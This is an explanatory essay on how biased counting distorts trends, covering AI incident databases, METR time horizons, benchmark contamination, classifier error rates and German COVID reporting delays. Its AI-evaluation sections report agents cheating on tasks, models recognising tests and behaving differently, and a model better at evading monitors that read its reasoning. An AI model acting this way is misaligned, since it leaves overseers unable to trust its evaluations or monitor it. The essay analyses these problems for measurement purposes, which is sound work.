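Before a journalist can report a harm, someone must recognise that an AI system was involved, keep a record and tell somebody. A chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media easily meets these conditions. But if a credit-scoring system unfairly marks down people in certain postcodes, the victims may never find out. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion seldom produce an event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that news-based databases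 over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

Both Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues break an incident count into three factors:

C = E × h × s.

The number of entries a database of AI harms gains in a year is the exposure, times the harm per unit of exposure, times the share of harms that reaches the database. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, and one in 10,000 does harm. If 2% of those 1,000 harms reach the database, it gains 20 entries. The next year there are 20 million conversations with the same risk per conversation, so there are 2,000 harms. Journalists are now more interested, and 3% of the harms reach the database, which gains 60 entries. The yearly count has tripled, but the chatbot is no more dangerous to use. The count would also have tripled if the risk per conversation had halved and the share reported had risen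 to 6%.

Exposure and reporting tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, warns that public attention produces more reports just as usage grows. It expects the opposite effect later, when AI failures become too routine to make the news. The misuse figures AI companies publish have a related weakness, since a company that spends more on detection will find more misuse.

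Dividing by exposure addresses only one of these problems. The other has no equivalent of test positivity, because nobody records how many uses of AI a journalist examined and found harmless. The parallel with test positivity is an inference, but it explains why researchers have had to use cruder measures of attention, such as Google searches.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a count based on news reports. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage once a year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues used these records to find out how much can be learned from the AI Incident Database alone.

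They propose judging which of six phases each type of AI harm is in. The first is no evidenced occurrence, which may only mean that nobody has noticed the harm. The second is rare occurrence, and the third is rapid expansion, in which incidents grow faster than use of the technology. In the fourth and fifth, the harm has settled at a steady rate and is called endemic, first unmitigated and then mitigated. The sixth is rare and mitigated. Each phase suggests a response, from watching for early signs to compulsory reporting and audits.

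Their method makes three corrections before it assigns a phase. First, it uses past delays between incidents and reports to estimate how many recent incidents have yet to appear, and scales up the latest months to match. Second, it divides the counts by exposure where exposure data exist. Third, it uses Google searches to estimate how many reports public interest alone would produce. The team did not apply this last correction to cars because they judged bursts of coverage after crashes too brief to matter.

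The database had 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025, drawn from 565 media reports, and 57% of the months had none. When both sources were available, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.123. Shifting the database by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to only 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The method put the two series in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

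In October 2023, Cruise, one of the operators, suspended its self-driving cars after one of them struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the California records fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. But the risk from self-driving cars, as measured in the AI Incident Database, rose because the suspension brought a burst of news coverage. This rise also casts doubt on the decision not to correct for media attention.

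Under-reporting is only one reason for the mismatch. Some of the 75 incidents happened outside California, and some involved Teslas supervised by a human driver. One concerned the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, and another was an allegation that Tesla had misrepresented its software. A fairer test would have limited the database to collisions of driverless test cars in California, although that would have left very few incidents to analyse.

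Abraham and colleagues also overstate the evidence on risk per mile. From December 2020 to November 2024, there were 39 incidents in the database and 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. They describe this rate as declining and infer that growth in driving, not worsening safety, accounts for the incidents. But the decline could easily be chance (p = 0.274), and the incident count, unlike the mileage, isn't limited to California.

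Abraham and colleagues conclude that their statistical method and others like it are inadequate for judging risk without experts. To show what experts could add, they read the incident reports and picked out three turning points: the first incident in California involving Waymo, another operator, in February 2016; the spread of Cruise's cars by June 2022; and Cruise's exit after October 2023. They say two of these match important shifts in the official collision record.

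This is weak evidence for expert judgement. The team did not convene a panel, and they knew the industry's history and had the official data before they began. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so their turning points mark changes in how much the cars drove and cannot show changes in how safely they drove. The evidence that the statistical method failed is much stronger than the evidence that the alternative worked.

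The team also applied the method to deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people, but no official record exists to check these results against. They used 296 incidents and estimated exposure from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools. The adjusted figures rose to a lasting higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The team links this rise to the release of face-swapping tools such as Roop, but in the appendix they attribute a 2023 surge to Roop. The same 43 months are "endemic mitigated" under the six-phase rules but "endemic unmitigated" under the simpler rules in the main text. The higher level may be real, but the phase depends heavily on the analyst's choices.

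The public does not see those choices. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a study had found such fraud taking place on "an industrial scale". Abraham and colleagues mention this as a sign of how much people want such judgements.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues rely less on the databases. After writing their four-part question, they estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and grade the evidence for each. Direct measurements from an authoritative source get the best grade, followed by estimates pieced together from partial sources, and then ranges from experts. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

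The two trends together give one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per use is rising | Harm per use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure is rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure is falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

The main example is the question about chatbots and self-harm. Two broad entries account for almost all of the 10,000 or more harms implied by the AI Incident Database for 2025. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote various harms. If OpenAI had not published its figures, the count would have been much lower without any difference in how safe its chatbot was.

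The OECD monitor had the opposite problem because it listed many entries for few events. It produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They therefore built their main estimate from other sources. They started with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, scaled it up to cover other chatbots, and took the American share. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's tests, the team estimated that undesired responses fell from about 60% of these conversations to 20% in August 2025 and 8% in October. By these estimates, harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025,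 while the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%.

The result is "Mitigating", although the number of harmful conversations grew by about two thirds. When the team allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in exposure, "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%.

The estimated fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and the team applied that result to every other chatbot. OpenAI also ran those tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so the 60% figure is probably too high for ordinary ones. The estimate shows that safety per conversation could have improved while total harm grew, but it is weak evidence that this happened across the industry.

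The paper's appendix has a stronger example. US companies must report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems to the federal road safety regulator. Reports that matched the team's question nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Estimated miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million over the same period, so crashes per million miles fell by about 40%, from about 9.4 to 5.5.

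The weak point is the mileage for 2025, which the team extrapolated from Waymo's announcements and the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. With either share alone, the crash rate for 2025 would be roughly 4.4 or 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the rate still falls even if the mileage estimate is off by a large amount.

### When a biased count still gives the right trend

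Mengesha and colleagues argue that a trend can be sound even when the level is wrong, because a stable bias cancels out when analysts compare two periods. In terms of the formula,

C₂/C₁ = (true harms in period 2 / true harms in period 1) × (s₂/s₁).

If a database captures 2% of harms in both years, the last term is 1 and the count gives the right trend. If it captures 2% in the first year and 6% in the second, the count triples even if the number of harms stays the same.

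The argument is correct, but its condition is hard to meet. American case counts did not meet it in 2020, when the ascertainment rate roughly doubled, or in 2022, when most testing moved to the home. AI incident counts seem even less likely to meet it, since news interest changes quickly and a single company disclosure can add thousands of harms to the count. Using the same collection procedure each year is not enough if different people supply the data. For example, Verizon's yearly reports on data breaches show confirmed breaches at large financial firms falling from 117 to 50, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data, and declined to classify the trend.

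Analysts can still draw conclusions if they can say how much the share of harms that gets reported might have changed. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a method associated with the economist Charles Manski, which gives a range of possible answers instead of assuming that the missing data don't matter. Suppose a database's yearly count rises from 100 to 300, and the share it captures could be anywhere from 5% to 20% in either year. The true number of harms was then between 500 and 2,000 in the first year and between 1,500 and 6,000 in the second, so harm might have fallen by a quarter or risen twelvefold. But if an independent source, such as compulsory crash reports, showed that the share was between 8% and 12% in both years, the same tripling would mean harm had at least doubled.

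## Errors and distortions in the tests themselves

The simple formula for published cases doesn't account for wrong test results. A laboratory can miss an infection or report one in someone who isn't infected.

### False positives when infection is rare

A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. If a test has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the probability that someone who tests positive is infected depends heavily on how common the infection is.

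| Share infected | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 95 | 98% |
| 1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.05% | 45 | 100 | 31% |

When 0.1% of the people tested are infected, more than half of the positive results are wrong, even if the test is right 99.9% of the time. False positives also make changes in the infection rate look smaller. If the infected share halves to 0.05%, positive results fall by only 24%, from 190 to 145 per 100,000 tests.

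Statisticians can correct for this if they know the test's error rates:

true share = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With 190 positives in 100,000 tests, the formula correctly gives 0.1%. But a tiny error in the assumed specificity makes the estimate badly wrong. If the laboratory assumes 99.85% instead of the true 99.9%, the estimate drops to 0.04%, and if it assumes 99.95%, the estimate rises to 0.16%.

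In the summer of 2020, when infections in Britain were rare, some commentators argued that most new cases were false positives. The Office for National Statistics answered with data from its random sample of households, in which 159 of 208,730 swabs were positive over six weeks that summer. Even if all 159 were false positives, the test's specificity would have been 99.92%, so false positives could not explain the much higher rates that autumn.

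False negatives can also distort case counts. In October 2021, British health officials suspended testing at a private laboratory in Wolverhampton that had wrongly given negative results to an estimated 43,000 people, mostly in south-west England. These errors made the region's published case counts too low for about a month.

Whether a test result is an error can depend on what it is used for. A PCR test repeatedly copies the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect, so it also picks up fragments that remain after the infection is over. A patient can test positive for weeks after ceasing to be infectious. The result correctly shows that the patient had the virus recently, but it is misleading when used to decide whether the patient should isolate today. Late in a wave, old infections can make up a growing share of positives, and the case curve then falls more slowly than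 transmission does.

### Searching for rare behaviour in AI models

The same arithmetic applies when developers look for rare bad behaviour by an AI model. They can't read millions of conversations themselves, so they use a classifier, a program (often another AI model) that flags suspicious ones for review.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 conversations, and the classifier has the same error rates as the test above. In a million conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 real cases and about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 12 is correct. If the next model misbehaves half as often, the published count of flags falls only from about 1,090 to 1,045, which hides most of the improvement. If the model stays the same but the developer halves the classifier's false positives, the count falls to about 590, which could be mistaken for a large improvement in the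 model.

The British statisticians' argument also applies to classifiers. If a classifier flags 0.1% of all conversations, it cannot wrongly flag much more than 0.1% of the harmless ones, so a developer can calculate an upper limit on the false positive rate without checking any flags.

A second, more careful check removes most of the remaining errors. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, checks this way for agents that cheated on its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff, language models and keyword searches first flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then check them and settle any changes to the scores.

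Missed cases are harder to find because nobody reviews the conversations that the classifier passed. In the example, ten real cases remain among roughly a million unflagged conversations, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of them would have about a one in ten chance of finding even one case. An easier method is to collect known examples and count how many the classifier catches. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a public dataset of behaviour that threatens the integrity of tests, some natural and some prompted. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has used the dataset to measure how reliably different monitors detect problems. However, the prompted examples may be easier to catch than the natural ones.

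### How METR computes a time horizon

Capability scores are also hard to interpret, because a score of 70% on a benchmark means little to anyone who has not seen the tasks. METR's time horizon is meant to express ability in a familiar unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

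METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task against the clock. It combines their successful times with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. An AI agent then tries each task six to eight times, and a program usually marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives an equation equivalent to

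p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent has a 50% chance on a four-hour task, an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. If β is 0.6 instead, the 50% horizon is still four hours, but the 80% horizon drops from one hour to 24 minutes.

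People often misread the result. A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success also varies among four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

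### Two task suites

The first suite had about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR enlarged it to 228 similar tasks in early 2026. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check of the answer, and none takes a human more than 30 hours. The 2025 paper, which used the first suite, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

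METR published its second suite on November 20, 2026. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the main changes are the addition of tasks estimated to take humans far longer and of more open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI tests, and the METR researchers who scored the tests considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

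The newest published time horizon is about one human working week, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the horizon of leading models is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes both figures from The Information, a technology news site. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates and that the suite has few judgement tasks. The one-week figure is therefore based on weaker data than the earlier horizons, since METR had usable human times for 71% of the tasks in the old suite.

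### When models outgrow the tasks

METR needed longer tasks because the first suite could no longer measure the best models. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. Once an agent completes most of the longest tasks, there is little data above that length, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

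The error margins show this happening. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that the interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

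Near the limit, better results can even lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR altered the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few careless failures on easy tasks force it to slope gently, which pushes the 50% point out to longer tasks. Removing those failures let the curve drop more steeply.

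In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Errors in the human times probably inflate the longest horizons too. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the highest recorded times probably include many that somebody overestimated. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

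Another suite, which measures the length of tasks a model can do without first writing out its reasoning, has run into the same limit. Its designers had predicted that this length, called the time horizon, could exceed seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's between eight minutes and an hour. The estimate cannot be more exact because the model is close to solving the whole suite.

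### The critics of the time horizon

The most thorough statistical critique is *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), by Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's equation assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes the task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, using one flexible curve for all 26 models.

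They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rises fairly steadily with length outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. To check their curve, they split the tasks into five groups of related tasks and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their versions were more accurate than METR's best version on all 12 measures, although the difference for most individual models was too small to be sure of.

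The critique changes the estimates most for GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of two to 15 minutes, and hardly changes those for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled their own estimates of each model's general ability, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. So the chart may rank software skill well even where its units are misleading. But the relationship may not stay regular beyond 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch among week-long tasks, models could cross it quickly and appear to improve suddenly.

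In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all fails, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, and the suite already had few of the tasks that mattered. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, objected that large conclusions rested on just 14 samples.

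The declining curve also cannot show that agents become less likely to go wrong as a task proceeds, although some analysts read it that way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk of failure per minute, can produce exactly the same curve, because the long tasks that agents complete tend to be the easy ones. In each of the paper's four experiments on two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy on the first steps, which the short and long versions had in common. So a long task isn't equivalent to several short ones in a row, and results on short tasks are a poor guide to long ones.

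The growth rate is more robust than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A stable bias cancels out of the trend, as it does in incident counts, but the trend would be wrong if the bias varied with task length, for example because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. ErnestScribbler could not test that without more data.

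In January 2026, METR published a list of the figure's limitations, written by one of the method's main authors (METR, 2026). Horizons for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The list also includes a reason to expect test scores to overstate performance on real work. Companies can train models on any task that a program can mark, so METR's tasks resemble the training more closely than most jobs do.

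Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure that gap with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The comparison is rough because Naam's source inferred the longer horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and because staff delegate a different mix of tasks from METR's. Still, a factor of more than 30 is too large to attribute to statistical noise, and is a reason that nobody should treat a time horizon as the length of job that a company can safely delegate.

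### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark's answers can leak into training data, which researchers call contamination, and a model may then pass by reproducing them instead of reasoning. In medical testing terms, contamination produces false positives, because the model passes without having the ability being tested. It can also create a false upward trend in scores, since later models have usually trained on more recent copies of the internet, which are more likely to contain the answers.

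SWE-bench Verified became the standard example. It contained 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model received the code and a description of the bug, and automatic tests checked its fix. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after professional programmers had screened the problems, and AI developers soon reported their scores on it with almost every major model release.

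In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report the score and advised other developers to stop too. It had found that, for some tasks, leading models from several companies could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the problem. The repairs had been public for years, so the models had probably seen them in training. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that its models often failed, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. Many of the automatic tests rejected correct repairs, for instance by requiring a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

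These flaws are false negatives, and they make contamination worse. About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so if nobody could solve those fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best models had recently reached about 81%. From there, a model that had memorized the required names could gain more points than one that had improved at programming. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, also reports that a substantial share of successes on SWE-bench reflect weak tests or leaked answers.

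Keeping tasks private is the obvious defence against contamination, and it also lets testers check for contamination by comparing results with and without the public tasks. About 15% of METR's first suite is public. Most models have similar horizons with and without those tasks, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR leaves them out. The drop may be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of problems about optimising machine learning code, and Opus 4.6 also did well on such problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter, though there are too few public tasks to be certain.

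### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools and computing budget. A test with too little elicitation can miss an ability, much as a careless swab can miss an infection. The effect of elicitation on scores is well documented, but the comparison to swabbing is an inference.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, under the organisers' spending limit. The same model scored 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. Results also depend on the harness, Chen and colleagues' term for the software that gives a model its tools, stores its notes and lets it retry after a failure. They report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and they list as unresolved how much of the ability comes from the model and how much from the harness.

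Testers also choose how many attempts to give a model, and keeping only the best one raises its score. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. METR's data show this in the tasks where every attempt had the same result.

METR tries to limit these effects by adjusting the harness on a small practice set before it runs the real tasks, and by checking that the model had a large enough budget. This takes judgement and time, so an outside group with two weeks and a modest budget may well get a lower score than the developer, even if neither makes a mistake. A score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because someone else may later draw out the ability that the testers missed. A series of scores also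 mixes progress in models with progress in tools, because testers generally give new models better tools than the old models had.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognise that its behaviour is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. Tests for a virus do not have this problem, because its genetic material is the same whether or not anyone is looking for it.

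OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But the system card, the safety report released with the models, also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

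A hypothetical example shows why the two results should be considered together. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the runs it believes are real work and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of test runs, its measured misbehaviour rate is 4.2%. If its successor recognises 60% but is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls by almost 40%, to 2.6%, while the rate in real use stays at 5%. Nobody has published the figures needed to do this calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra. Recognising a test could also make a model misbehave more, if it concludes that nothing is at stake. Either way, equal scores from two models are weak evidence of equal behaviour when one recognises tests more often.

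The same doubt applies to comparisons between companies. In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. It includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
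| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to result from the choice of scenarios. If each scenario counts equally, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25. The order of the first two models is less certain, because a single scenario could explain the whole difference between them. Detection errors also matter at rates this low. If the detection method wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest runs, most of GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be false positives.

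GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in the table, but its developer also reported more signs of evaluation awareness. The model may cheat less, or it may have recognised some of the scenarios as tests, and the rate alone can't show which. High rates are easier to interpret, because a model that cheats in most of its runs is plainly not putting on good behaviour for the test.

Evaluators respond by making tests look more like ordinary work and by searching the model's written reasoning and internal activity for signs that it suspects a test. Some publish the rate of such signs next to the rate of bad behaviour, so that readers can see whether both have moved. Developers can also compare test results with samples of real use. Written reasoning is the most convenient of these sources. METR found in 2025 that monitors with access to it were highly effective when a model needed to reason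 to do its task, largely because models nearly always wrote down their plans for evading the monitor. GPT-6.2 Astra was later found to be better at evading such monitors in some tests, which suggests that evaluators cannot count on these monitors to remain effective.

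## Reporting delays and revised figures

Even correct results can mislead if they arrive late. The newest points on a chart get the most attention but are the least complete, so a growing epidemic can look as if it is shrinking.

### Germany's hospitalisation incidence

On November 18, 2021, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the 16 German states agreed to tie restrictions to a single indicator, the seven-day hospitalisation incidence per 100,000 residents. *Merkel* (2021), the German Federal Government's summary for the public, lists three thresholds. At 3 or higher, a state would admit only vaccinated or recovered people to restaurants, hotels and cultural events. Above 6, these people would also need a negative test in places such as clubs and bars. The state would take further measures above 9, if not earlier, and these could include limits on private contacts.

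The summary describes the incidence as the number of patients admitted to hospital within seven days, but the Robert Koch Institute grouped patients by the date a local health office registered their positive test, not the date of admission (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023, *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*).

Suppose an office registers a woman's test on November 1, she enters hospital on November 10, and the institute hears about it on November 13. Each figure covers the seven days up to its date, so she belongs in the figures for November 1 to 7. The institute had already published all seven before she entered hospital. It revises them upwards, but the first published values never include her. The same is true of anyone else who enters hospital more than a week after registration.

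For patients like her, the total delay is the time from the registered test to admission plus the time from admission to the report. If the institute had counted by admission date, only the second part would have mattered.

The definition did not lengthen every delay, however. Hospitals test patients on arrival, so an office may register the test after the admission. Weigert, Hartl and colleagues (2021), in *Hospitalisierungsinzidenz*, compared delays in Bavaria counted from each date and found that they tended to be shorter when counted from the test's registration. About 8,750 reports had no delay when counted from registration, compared with about 5,000 when counted from admission. The definition mainly delayed the counting of people who tested positive before they became seriously ill.

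Nationally, the first value for a day included 50–60% of the patients the institute eventually counted for that day. The share reached about 85% after 14 days, and more than 3% were still missing after 70 days. The first value included more than 75% of the eventual count in Bremen but less than 50% in Saxony.

The agreement referred to each state's "reported hospitalisation rate", in the words of the German Federal Government's *Video conference between the Federal Chancellor and the Heads of Government* (2021). In practice, this meant the first value, which officials did not update when late reports arrived. The final value is

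final value = first value / share reported on the first day.

A first value of 3.0 later rises to 4.0 if it was 75% complete, roughly as in Bremen, and to 6.0 if it was 50% complete, roughly as in Saxony. With a first value of 3.0, both states would be exactly at the first threshold, although Saxony would have 50% more patients per resident than Bremen.

Changes in completeness over time are harder to spot. If the final value in Saxony rises from 6.0 to 7.0 while first-day completeness falls from 50% to 40%, the first reported value falls from 3.0 to 2.8, and the state drops below the threshold as its hospitals fill up. Completeness did fall suddenly in Saxony in mid-November 2021, when hospitals could not cope with the number of patients.

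Saxony's case counts had a similar problem a few weeks later. The Local's *Germany's Covid incidence sinks* (2021) reported 949 new cases there on December 7, down from about 4,242 the day before and 6,627 a week earlier. Neighbouring Saxony-Anhalt, with a much smaller population, registered 3,009 that day. Reporting delays tend to lengthen when health services are busiest, so a sudden fall at the height of a wave may mean that those services are overloaded.

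### The case for the German definition

The Robert Koch Institute's *COVID-19-Hospitalisierungen in Deutschland* (2023) explains why the institute used the test date instead of the admission date. Some reports had no admission date, and health offices had to find it later, so using the test date let the institute include more patients. Where both dates were available, they were often close together.

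The Bavarian data support this. About 30% of hospital patients there had no recorded admission date. For the other 70%, the curves based on admission dates and test dates were similar, especially from the spring of 2021. Weigert and colleagues still thought the institute was discarding useful information, and proposed using the test date only when the admission date was unknown.

These are good reasons for the dating rule, but they do not justify applying thresholds to the first value. Wolffram and colleagues, who included staff of the institute, defend that choice separately, arguing that a legal rule needs a simple, unambiguous number and that a statistical model with many adjustable settings is hard to write into binding law. They also acknowledge that the same first value can mean quite different things in different places and at different times.

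The institute published estimates that allowed for late reports, but not for the current day or the two days before it, because estimates for those days were sometimes unstable. The thresholds therefore depended on a raw figure for the days that the institute considered too uncertain to correct. Waiting two weeks would have made the figure about 85% complete, but it would also have delayed restrictions during a fast-growing wave.

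Others tried to work around the delays. RWI, a German economic research institute, calculated that over several months the published incidence had differed by about 48% from the incidence after late reports were added. It suggested instead using case rates weighted by each age group's risk of hospitalization. In December, CODAG (2021), a research group at the University of Munich, published a table showing its own estimate for each state next to the official value used to set restrictions.

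### How a nowcast works

CODAG's estimates were nowcasts, which predict the final value of a recent, still-incomplete figure. Actuaries developed the basic technique for insurance claims that arrive late. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version that starts with a table called a reporting triangle. Each row is a period in which events happened, and each column is a reporting delay. The invented example below counts hospital patients by the week of their positive test.

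| Week of test | Reported the same week | Reported one week later | Reported two weeks later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 32 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 62 | 34 | 24 | 120 |
| 3 | 70 | 42 | Not yet known | 112 |
| 4 | 80 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 80 |

The last column seems to show a peak in week 2 and then a fall of a third. To correct it, the analyst first works out how much each week's total usually grows as late reports arrive. Weeks 1 to 3 together had 180 patients reported in the same week and 288 by a week later, so the first multiplication factor is 288/180, or 1.6. Weeks 1 and 2 together had 176 patients after one week and 220 after two, so the second factor is 220/176, or 1.25.

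Multiplying the week 3 count by the second factor alone gives 112 × 1.25 = 140. Multiplying the week 4 count by both factors gives 80 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 160. The corrected totals are 100, 120, 140 and 160, so the number of patients is rising steadily.

The analyst then estimates how wrong the nowcast might be by repeating the calculation for earlier weeks, using only the data available at the time, and comparing the results with the counts reported later. The 80 patients already reported for week 4 are certain, so only the estimate of 80 still to come can be wrong. If earlier estimates of the missing patients were usually off by no more than 25%, the range for the week 4 total is 140 to 180.

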